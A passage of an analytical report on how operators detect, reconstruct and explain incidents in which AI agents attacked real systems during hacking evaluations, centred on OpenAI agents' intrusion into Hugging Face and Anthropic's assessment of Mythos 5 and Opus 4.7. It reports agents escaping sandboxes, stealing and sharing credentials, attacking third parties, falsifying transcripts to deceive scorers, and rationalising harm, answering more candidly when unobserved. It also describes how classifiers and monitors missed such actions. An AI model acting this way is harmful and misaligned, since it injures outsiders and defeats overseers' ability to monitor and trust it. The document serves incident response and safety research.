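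Harmful actions may also look similar to permitted ones. Anthropic tested three of its incidents against the auto-mode classifier in Claude Code, its coding tool, which checks certain actions before the agent takes them. The classifier would have blocked 66 per cent of the actions in the PyPI incident and 55 per cent in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7 per cent in the incident involving an internal research model. Anthropic suggests that this last run looked unusually like a regular capture-the-flag task, which the classifier had instructions not to block. A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor that relies on it.

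Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check, but four is a small number. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still have about a 6 per cent chance (0.5⁴) of finding all four, so the result doesn't rule out such a search by the usual 95 per cent standard.

The search could perform worse than this suggests, because its designers knew what those four incidents looked like. A harder test would be to have people who did not help build the classifier write invented incidents, then plant these in the transcripts and count how many the classifier catches.

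### What a random sample can show

Anthropic's initial scan escalated 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, or about 1.9 per cent. The second stage never read the remaining transcripts, roughly 472 million. An operator could check these by closely examining a random sample. Suppose it examined 300,000 of them and found no incident.

If a proportion *p* of the unflagged transcripts contained an incident, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* would be about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For large samples, the bound is very close to 3/*n*. With 300,000 transcripts, it is 1 in 100,000, so there could still be up to about 4,700 incidents among the 472 million.

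The true number could easily be zero, but proving that by sampling is impractical. To lower the upper bound to 100 incidents, the operator would have to examine about 14 million transcripts, more than Claude reviewed in the second stage. For a 95 per cent chance of catching a single remaining incident, the operator would have to examine 95 per cent of the unflagged transcripts, about 448 million.

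The calculation also assumes that whoever examines the sample recognises every incident in it. At ten minutes each, 300,000 transcripts would take people 50,000 hours to read, so a model would probably do most of the reading. If it recognised only half of the incidents, the upper bound would double to about 9,400. Sampling the unflagged transcripts also can't reveal incidents among the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed, or in transcripts outside the 481 million. The operator would need a separate sample to check Claude's decisions, and a better inventory to find the missing transcripts.

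Simple random sampling is inefficient here because the known incidents are concentrated. In the July search, about 1 run in 23,500 involved a break-in. The seven runs behind all four incidents were about 1 in 69 million of the wider set. An operator that can closely examine 300,000 transcripts would do better to choose most of them from hacking exercises and from runs whose network records show unexplained outside connections. It should still examine a smaller random sample of everything else, in case it is wrong about where incidents happen.

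### Should operators search everything?

One reason to search everything is that the July failure left an affected party uninformed for longer. Another is that incidents can also occur outside hacking exercises. The Philadelphia tip came from a task that involved trying out web pages. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 tried to probe or break its sandbox in about 60 per cent of runs of simulated software and data-engineering tasks that could not be completed any other way. The tasks were artificial, so that figure can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary work, but it is a reason to include such work in a search.

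The most obvious objection is cost. Searching in stages reduces it considerably, because a quick scan for network addresses can set aside about 98 per cent of transcripts, leaving a model to read only the rest. That is still a lot of work, particularly when single runs last more than a day, but it seems feasible for the largest developers. OpenAI has also reviewed the reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. A small company using somebody else's agent may have to settle for checking its network records and the transcripts they point to.

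A full search also takes time, but an operator can notify the people it has already identified while it keeps searching, as long as it makes clear that the search isn't finished.

Privacy is a stronger objection to searching customers' transcripts than to searching the groups Anthropic listed, which came from its own testing and training. Customers may not expect anyone to search their transcripts for incidents. An operator could start by checking only the destinations of tool calls, and read the contents only when a destination looked wrong. This would miss harm done on a site the agent had permission to use, such as an abusive message sent through the right contact form. It still seems a reasonable compromise for customer data, because the alternative is to read millions of private conversations to look for a handful of incidents.

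False alarms may be the hardest practical problem. Anthropic's four incidents came from only seven runs. If the second stage had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had to check about 9,200 false alarms alongside those seven runs. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the company kept using those environments longer than it should have.

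Hacking evaluations make this worse, because so much of what happens in them looks suspicious. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests in its public products, flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each of the three incident transcripts it tested. Many of those turns came before the agent had reached the internet. The company doesn't use these classifiers in hacking evaluations because they flag so much. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so an alarm for any rule-breaking would go off too often there to be much use.

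Better tools should help reviewers find these incidents. AISI has released one called Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Operators could also reduce false alarms by checking whether an agent sent anything to a system outside the exercise, rather than whether it misbehaved, which is often a matter of judgement. The narrower question is mostly factual, and staff can check it against proxy and flow logs. If an agent did send something outside, those logs also give investigators a list of destinations to start from.

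## How is the sequence of events rebuilt and traced to its source?

Once investigators know that an agent acted against outsiders, they have to work out what it did, in what order, and who was running it. The Hugging Face intrusion is the best case to learn from, because the victim, Hugging Face, and the operator, OpenAI, each reconstructed the events and published their findings. Hugging Face first noticed strange activity on its servers and didn't know who was responsible, while OpenAI started from an alert about its own systems that it had no reason to connect with Hugging Face.

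### From scattered logs to a timeline

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. It dated the first action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

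Hugging Face's own logs could not have supplied all of this. The agents worked from an outside machine, a code-running service that somebody had put online through the cloud company Modal. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched the commands in them with records from Hugging Face's own servers. The agents did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July, so without the outside logs the timeline would probably have started two days late. Other victims may be unable to get such logs, and copying them from a stranger's machine can raise legal problems. Asking the hosting company to preserve the logs is safer but slower.

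Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had split, compressed and encrypted their data. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, investigators who reproduced the agents' encryption key found four times as many exposed secrets, such as passwords and access keys, as a plain scan of the logs had. A company that searched only the readable text could have left most of its stolen passwords in use. Hugging Face deciphered most, but not all, of the agents' payloads (the commands and data they sent).

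Investigators then had to merge entries from several machines into one sequence. This involves correcting the clocks, but the entries' contents also help establish the order, since an agent can't use a password before obtaining it. noze reports that the agents' messages also carried sequence numbers. These can settle the order of two messages when the clocks disagree, and a missing number suggests a lost message.

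A cluster is a set of related actions, and the average one here contained about three. Grouping helps because agents repeat themselves often. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), an analysis by the AI security company HiddenLayer of files that the agents left in two public repositories, describes an exploit they used against six copies of the same program within six minutes, with identical output. An investigator can treat that as a single event, but the individual entries are still worth keeping in case only one of six near-identical attempts worked.

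noze gives Hugging Face's count for each day:

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up outside it |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's systems and spreading through them |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and to reach source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

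A low count, such as the one for 10 July, can mean that the agents did little or that less of the log survived.

### What worked, what failed and what is missing

Most of the actions "went nowhere", according to a passage of the report that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators have to identify the ones that succeeded by using evidence from the target's side, such as a file it returned or a login it accepted.

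The number of failed attempts is a poor measure of the damage. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one stored object that contained 136 keys. Dubach also recommends reporting access, modification and publication separately. The agents gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code, and the company found no unauthorised change in anything it released. Reporting only the second finding would suggest that the agents could not reach the source code.

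The agents also left misleading evidence. A post from SANS, a security training organisation, by a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, describes logs full of agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face couldn't tell this code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. That was probably the right choice, because a victim needs to know which systems it can trust and can often settle that by rebuilding them, without first explaining every suspicious file.

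Gaps in the record are harder to describe than the events it contains. Hugging Face said its total covered only the actions it was "able to recover". HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of the 544 files it had catalogued, and their upload times covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. Those files contain no trace of the methods the agents used to get into Hugging Face. HiddenLayer warned readers not to conclude from this that the break-in had happened some other way, because its files came from a later stage.

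Investigators can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing by comparing two sets of records. Suppose the public files contained traces of 400 distinct actions, and 380 of these, or 95 per cent, also appeared in Hugging Face's timeline. If the timeline included the same share of all other actions, the true total would be about 17,600 ÷ 0.95, or roughly 18,500. These numbers are invented, and the method assumes that an action's presence in one set doesn't make it more likely to be in the other. That assumption is doubtful here because noisy actions tend to leave traces in many places, so the estimate would probably be too low. Readers would still learn more from it than from the word "recovered".

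Hugging Face also revised its account several times. It first gave the wrong duration, then clarified that the recovered campaign had lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half that the agents spent inside its infrastructure. In an earlier version, excerpted by skybrian, Hugging Face stated that the agents had accessed benchmark solutions stored in five customers' datasets. In the version Schneier quotes, it describes five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to such solutions. Dubach reports that Hugging Face made this change on 30 July, when it also clarified that an unknown third party had set up the outside machine.

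The account of how staff noticed the intrusion changed too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credited software that correlated several warning signals. The later report, according to noze's summary, conceded that the alerts were not combined and escalated as they should have been during the attack. The first version is considerably more flattering, but the two are compatible if the correlation came late.

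### Language models as log analysts

Seventeen thousand actions are too many for people to reconstruct by hand in the days after a break-in, so Hugging Face had its own AI agents read the whole log. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days.

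The staff first sent the logs to leading commercial models through their providers' online services, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests. Analysing an attack requires giving a model large quantities of real attack commands, and the safety systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, which contained live credentials, inside the company. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia adds that local models can reduce costs and avoid providers' rate limits, although she has a reason to favor them because she teaches a course on using them.

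Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. The advice seems sound for any organisation with the hardware to run one. A small company might do better to arrange in advance for a forensic firm to do the analysis. Providers could also approve known investigators ahead of time, but the investigators would still be sending stolen credentials to an outside company.

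Some of a model's output in this work is easy to check. If a model proposes a way to decode a message, ordinary software can test it. The agents' messages included checksums, short values calculated from the contents, which a wrong decoding would almost certainly fail to match. Hugging Face also compared the actions it had decoded with its own servers' logs. Its most reassuring conclusions were supported by evidence that did not depend on a model's reading. Network-flow records showed no bulk extraction from an internal database, and the hashes of Hugging Face's published software matched the expected values.

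Judgements are harder to check. Whether an action was a decoy or a real attempt can depend on context that checksums don't cover, and the report's published summary gives no error rate for these judgements. Researchers from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, who investigated the same incident, describe the AI agents they used for analysis as "often-unreliable" (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Their classifier was so poor at telling apart two kinds of cheating that they merged the categories. This was sensible because it made the labels more reliable, which matters more here than precision.

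A simple safeguard is to make the model cite a log entry for every claim and have ordinary software look up the entry. Vobbili built a similar forensic tool, in which an AI analyst must reconcile its findings with those of a conventional program that extracts indicators of compromise. In a demonstration, the tool found a real command channel on one disk image and reported none on a clean one. Testing on clean data is useful because a model told to find an intrusion may well report one that never happened.

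People should also read a random sample of the original entries, including some that the model classified as unimportant. Checking only whether the final account sounds right would miss the lucky guesses that Yun and colleagues found.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not which model it was or whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarizes a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, lists this contact under 16 July instead.

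OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned accounts belonging to its internal package service, JFrog's Artifactory. Responders traced the activity to runs of ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability.

Investigators found the link to Hugging Face indirectly. They discovered that agents in an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file on a public storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They traced the file to a single account there, which belonged to an uninvolved user whose password the agents had found in a public archive of leaked text. From 9 to 13 July, the agents had used the account to store tools and stolen credentials.

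On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own incident. It also said its investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same Organization 1 account.

Each match had an innocent explanation. Hugging Face had begun replacing credentials widely as a precaution, so it might have replaced these two even if its intruder had not stolen them. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public places, where others could have found them too. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so one of its hostnames could plausibly appear in Hugging Face's logs for ordinary reasons. The password for the Organization 1 account was in a public archive, so two unrelated intruders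 might have used the account.

It is much less likely that all three coincidences happened at once, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose that before the exchange, the odds that the two companies were investigating the same intruder were 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that the replaced credentials were 10 times as likely to turn up if the intruder was the same as if it wasn't, the hostname 100 times as likely, and the shared account 200 times. If the three clues are independent, investigators can multiply the odds by each number in turn:

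| Evidence | Odds that the intruder was the same |
|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 |
| Credentials alone | 1 to 100 |
| Hostname alone | 1 to 10 |
| Account alone | 1 to 5 |
| All three | 200 to 1 |

The numbers are made up, and the clues were not fully independent. OpenAI found the credentials inside the shared account. If a second, unrelated intruder had been using that account, OpenAI would have found that intruder's stolen credentials there too. The credentials therefore add very little evidence beyond the account itself. Leaving them out reduces the odds to 20 to 1, which is still high enough to justify telling the other company immediately.

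The exchange with Hugging Face connected the two incidents, but OpenAI needed its own records to identify the intruder as its agent. Even if the same intruder was very likely behind both, it could have been an outside attacker who broke into both companies and kept everything they stole in one place. OpenAI could rule this out because it had linked the activity on its side to its own ExploitGym runs and had the transcripts to check.

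OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two incidents were probably linked, which was about as much as the evidence supported.

In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face mentioned that it had extracted indicators of compromise but listed none of them. If it had privately given AI developers the hostname and the account name, OpenAI could have searched for them three or four days earlier and might have found the match sooner. Publishing the account name would have been riskier because the account held live credentials.

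### Assigning actions to runs and models

It was known that OpenAI's agents were responsible, but not which ones. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them used the improvised message board and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The credentials recorded in the logs were little help in tracing activity to its source, because OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential, and the agents shared the credentials they stole.

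The message board was a better source. Agents chose names and signed their posts with them. An agent could only post by making a tool call, so the text of a message should also appear in the transcript of the run that wrote it. Wijk and colleagues worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Matching messages to transcripts still took care, because they had to reconstruct the timestamps, which may contain small errors, and their data was missing a small fraction of the activity.

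The agents' names could also be misleading. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned on a later visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. An agent called PHASEONE10841 had started the board and named itself after its task. A second agent with the same task arrived about ten hours later, took a similar name and directed much of the others' work. Anyone who mistook the two for one agent would have attributed the second agent's actions to the first. Agents could also choose any name they liked, so a name is weaker evidence of identity than a run identifier issued by the harness.

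With those precautions, investigators could trace some of the main steps to individual runs. An agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet on the morning of 10 July. Early the next day, it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return data they shouldn't have. Another agent repeated the method and posted its result, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. That afternoon, JAN183411 became the first to run its own commands on the servers. OpenAI's table of events doesn't use the agents' names, but it gives consistent times for finding the credentials (09:41 on 10 July), getting the servers to return the data (04:38 on 11 July) and running commands on them (16:07 that day).

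OpenAI also attributed the main chain of actions in the break-in to an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent, and a smaller set to GPT-5.6 Sol. One GPT-5.6 agent created a repository with somebody's leaked credentials, another ran code on a Hugging Face server, a third copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one, and a fourth read ten protected rows from another dataset.

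This division is not always clear. The agent that read the ten rows used a credential it got from the message board, and an agent in a different run had taken that credential from Hugging Face's servers. In another run, an agent downloaded results that other agents had already stolen and made public, without ever connecting to the compromised servers. Investigators can record separately who discovered a method, who passed it on, who used it and who received the results. An affected party mostly needs to know what happened to its data, and the operator can explain that without settling how much blame each run deserves. Someone studying how a model behaves needs the more detailed record.

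The transcripts were not fully reliable. Some agents made a transcript show a different command from the one that ran, in order to deceive the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all of them small, in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts that the researchers read, but neither report establishes whether they do.

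An operator should check the most serious tool calls against a record the agent could not alter. The victim often has the best such record. If a transcript shows a harmless request at the moment Hugging Face's server logged a harmful one from the same source, investigators should trust the server's log once they have ruled out a mismatch between the two clocks.

### Where the four companies' accounts agree and differ

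OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal have all described parts of the incident and agree on its outline. Agents got out through Artifactory, took over a service hosted on Modal, used it to break into Hugging Face, and were active there until 13 July.

Hugging Face's agreement with OpenAI about how the agents escaped adds no independent evidence, because Hugging Face could not see inside OpenAI's sandbox and its report cites OpenAI's announcement for that stage. JFrog's confirmation is stronger evidence because JFrog examined the product and had to fix it. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, found eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff in the release notes for JFrog's repaired version. This is more consistent with OpenAI's technical report, which describes several flaws, than with Hugging Face's summary, which mentions only one.

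The two main accounts of the break-in rest on largely separate evidence, so each can be checked against the other. OpenAI's report places the theft of a key to Hugging Face's private company network at 20:18 UTC on 11 July. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face found that the agents used such a key at 21:23, just over an hour later. Neither company's timeline contains both steps, but together they place the theft before the use, as expected.

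The accounts match less well at other points. Hugging Face dates the agents' first administrator-level command on the Modal-hosted machine to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI lists the first command of any kind there at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. Hugging Face dates administrator access to several of its groups of servers to 22:43 on 11 July, while OpenAI puts it around midnight.

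One wrong clock could not explain both a gap of more than seven hours and a gap of about one hour, unless the records came from different machines. OpenAI may have listed only steps it could confirm from its own transcripts, or the companies may have counted different things as the first event. The earlier time for the Modal-hosted machine seems more likely to be right, because Hugging Face had logs from that machine. If the machine's owner relies on the wrong time, they might look for damage from the wrong hour.

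The companies also differ over how the agents got into that machine. Modal's technology chief told Reuters that a customer had published an "unauthenticated endpoint", which anybody could use without logging in (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's report gives the same explanation, but its table of events also records agents sharing an access key for the customer's service. Perhaps the key was unnecessary, or unlocked something else. The companies agree that the agents got into the customer's own space and not into Modal's platform.

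Another apparent conflict concerns Hugging Face's source code. noze summarises Hugging Face's review as having found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches (separate working copies). But OpenAI reports that on 13 July an agent modified a private code repository and proposed a change, which never entered the released software. Dubach's version, in which no unauthorised change shipped, fits both accounts, so noze's summary may have left out a qualifying word such as "shipped".

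Each company says most about what it controls. JFrog covers the flaws in its product, and Modal covers whether its platform was compromised. OpenAI still doesn't name Organization 1, whose user had an account full of stolen credentials. Nobody has published an account of events from the person or group whose open service became the base for the whole attack. They may have kept logs that would resolve the seven-hour discrepancy.

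### Could Hugging Face have identified OpenAI alone?

Hugging Face had several clues without OpenAI's help. Its evidence contained the hostname of OpenAI's package service, and logs from the outside machine included attempts to submit answers to a hacking test. The agents had also looked for material connected with two particular benchmarks. By 16 July, Hugging Face had already concluded that the intruder seemed to be using a system built for security research.

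None of this identified the operator at the time. Many organisations run hacking benchmarks, and an attacker could copy the code of one. Hugging Face could not tell whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody can download. HiddenLayer found careful encryption and crude eight-line scripts from the same day, and concluded that it could not infer who was behind the tools from their quality. The agents had also routed their commands through ordinary public services, so many of the addresses in Hugging Face's logs would have led to those services and not to OpenAI.

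The hostname was the best lead. OpenAI's report doesn't include it, so outsiders can't judge whether it pointed obviously to OpenAI. Outsiders also don't know whether Hugging Face recognised its importance before or after OpenAI called. If staff had recognised it before the call, they would probably have contacted OpenAI, although they might reasonably have taken OpenAI for another victim.

Network records were a slower way to trace the agents to their source. Modal, its customer or Organization 1 may have logged the addresses the agents connected from, and some of these presumably belonged to OpenAI or its cloud provider. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which can compel companies to hand over such records. That can take weeks or months and works only if the records still exist.

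So Hugging Face might well have suspected OpenAI eventually. Proving it would have been much harder, since only OpenAI had the transcripts that tied the intrusion to particular runs and models. Without OpenAI's cooperation, Hugging Face could probably have shown that the attack passed through OpenAI's systems, but not whether an agent, an employee or an outside hacker had started it.

The outcome also depended on luck. OpenAI discovered the link because its agents had gone on to attack OpenAI and had used one outside account for both campaigns. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, or kept their stolen files in two places, OpenAI might have had no reason to call Hugging Face again after 17 July. Operators could rely less on luck by sending test traffic from addresses registered with a named contact, and by searching their own records whenever another company reports an attack by an unidentified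 AI agent.

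## Can investigators tell what the model knew and why it acted?

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), Anthropic withdrew its 30 July explanation that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Further tests had pointed to two faults in the models. The models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They also kept trying to finish the task when that could hurt someone, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

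"What the model knew" can mean several things, some of which investigators can test separately: whether a model can recognise a real system, whether it writes that the system is real, and whether its actions change when the evidence does. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package on PyPI, could usually recognise output from real systems. During the run, it almost never wrote that it was dealing with a real system, and its actions changed little in response to fairly strong hints that it was.

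### Four methods and their limits

Investigators usually start by reading the chain of thought alongside the actions, and Anthropic still treats this as its main method. But the reasoning may leave out what caused an action.

Investigators can also question the model. They cut the transcript off at some point, add a human message as if someone had interrupted the run, and collect the model's answers. These depend a good deal on the wording. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a specific question about whether the model was connected to the real internet. The answer is also new text, written just after the model has processed its own earlier justifications, so it isn't much like a human witness's memory.

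Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic used two of these tools. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of plain English, though the paragraph can contain fabricated details. A "template lens" measures how closely an activation resembles the average one that comes before a given word, and gives scores only for single words. Anthropic takes a result more seriously when both tools indicate the same concept, but still finds the results hard to interpret with confidence.

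Resampling is the closest of the four to a controlled experiment, because investigators can change one thing in the transcript, such as adding evidence that a server is real, and compare how often the model still takes the harmful action. It also doesn't depend on the model describing itself accurately. But the edits can't match the original environment perfectly, and neither can the tool responses that another Claude model invented in Anthropic's longer replays. A replay that starts halfway through a run also includes the harmful actions the model had already taken, which may make the model more likely to continue.

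Anthropic trusts reading and questioning the most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Resampling seems better for working out what would have stopped an agent, given that the July mistake came from taking a model's account of itself at face value. Anthropic also used AI models to grade most of the results and couldn't check every grade by hand. It therefore trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage, since a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions.

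Few operators can use all four methods. Customers often lack the full chain of thought, and they can't examine activations unless they can run the model themselves.

### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

The prompt for Mythos 5's exercise stated that the model had no internet access, and the practice network where it started was simulated. After about 30 actions, it used credentials it had found on that network to reach the real internet. It still mostly described what it encountered as simulated.

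Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was dealing with a real system. It showed each tool output from the run, without the rest of the transcript, to separate instances of the model and asked them whether the output was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. They judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be real. During the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72 per cent and did not address the question in 27 per cent.

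The comparison is slightly unfair because the separate instances were required to give an answer and the original model was not. Excluding the actions for which the original model gave no answer makes little difference, since it still labelled under 2 per cent of the rest as real.

A more serious objection is that the separate instances lacked the background Mythos 5 had. Its prompt stated that it was offline, and it had just come from a network that was fake, so it had some reason to demand more evidence. But the clues it saw should eventually have outweighed that reason. Suppose it began with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a simulation, then saw a series of independent clues that were each twice as likely on the real internet. Seven such clues would multiply the odds of the real internet by 128, making it slightly more likely than a simulation, and this run lasted almost 1,900 actions.

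The clues were not independent, because anyone who could build a replica of the whole internet would presumably copy its certificates and sign-up pages too. A model that accepts the replica idea can therefore explain away nearly any evidence against it. The sensible response is to test the idea, which Mythos 5 never did systematically.

Mythos 5's answers to questions are harder to defend. When Anthropic paused the transcript shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, up to about 88 per cent of the model's answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That figure fell to roughly 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero around action 1,400, when Mythos 5 published a package that real machines installed. Yet by then it had seen far more evidence that the internet was real.

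The answers also depended on their apparent audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when the question was presented as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, against 13 per cent otherwise. When it conceded some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the concession in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled down in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then dismissed that estimate as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

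To test whether Mythos 5's stated belief that the target was simulated affected what it did, Anthropic resampled the run from just before the model committed to its plan. The researchers edited the preceding output to include signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it took the next step outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. Adding evidence that the system was fake made no clear difference either. If the belief had been driving the attack, weakening it should have made the attack rarer.

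A blunter edit worked better. Anthropic added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. No replay then uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent Mythos 5 searched for a simulated way to upload it. The July explanation was therefore partly right. Mythos 5 did avoid the target when the text clearly ruled out a simulation, but it took any ambiguity as a reason to call the target simulated.

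None of the original prompts had stated which systems were in scope, so Anthropic also tried inserting a user message reminding the model that only systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model did not stop in any replay. When the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays. The share that stopped fell to 55 per cent when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45 per cent after two turns and 40 per cent after three.

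Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction it would otherwise follow. It found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. An operator probably shouldn't rely on the model to keep following a rule at the top of the prompt throughout a 30-hour run. The operator could repeat the rule or, better, have the harness enforce it.

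The interpretability results are weaker. Mythos 5 referred explicitly to a simulation in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these, the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, though nothing in the nearby text did. The lens also showed slightly more activity linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in passages that called the environment simulated (11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in comparable text). This could mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down. The 44 cases would be more informative if compared with the number from a run in which everything really was simulated.

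Elsewhere, the autoencoder's output described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes that the model was writing such a justification, so the tool may only have been summarising the text. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The evidence supports the conclusion that the model's confidence was unjustified, but not that it knew the truth and lied.

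### Two models with different failings

The July explanation fits Claude Opus 4.7 worst, because its chain of thought described the company it attacked as real. The model assumed the company was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it and its name was almost the same as the fictional target's.

When questioned in paused transcripts, Opus 4.7 said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised to access the system. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. Opus 4.7 conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It could evidently reach the right answer, but in replays without such questions it raised ownership or permission only 1.5 per cent of the time.

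Resampling gave a clear picture of what would have stopped it:

| Edit to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Domain record showing an established business | 67% |
| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| User message forbidding access | 0% |

Adding more evidence that the company was real did not change the model's behaviour, which makes sense if the model already accepted this. Before the edits, about 21 per cent of replays included attempts to change data, get past a login or scan the system. The banner cut this to about 2 per cent, and nearly all the remaining activity was reading.

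The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5. After its practice target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens (units of text, each about a word or less) testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Separate instances judged 66 per cent of the evidence from this stretch to be real, but the model had labelled only 31 per cent as real. It was less one-sided than Mythos 5, although the comparison favours it because the evidence came from the part of the run where it was actively considering the question. When Anthropic replayed the stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75 per cent of the time.

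This model also admitted at least some bias every time Anthropic asked about it. Near the end of the run, it recognised a real company's name and stopped attacking. When Anthropic resampled from that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so the transcript alone would make this safeguard look more reliable than it was.

How worrying that is depends on whether the chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions is independent of the others, which nobody has measured. If each stretch brought an independent 5.5 per cent chance, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions, because 0.945¹² is roughly 0.5. If the chances were closely linked, a model that didn't stop at first would be unlikely to stop later and might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. A transcript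 records only one of the many paths the model might have taken, so an operator that praises or blames a model for a single decision may be responding to luck.

Another set of replays suggests that letting a model quit a broken task is a simple precaution. Anthropic told the research model that it could end such a task with a command, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. The model then quit in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had also tried to quit, but its harness prevented it.

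### Replaying the attack on the maintainer

In August, AISI could not say when its agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, and described the evidence as mixed. On 23 October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which introduces a longer study of the attack on the open-source maintainer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from just before it submitted the malicious code.

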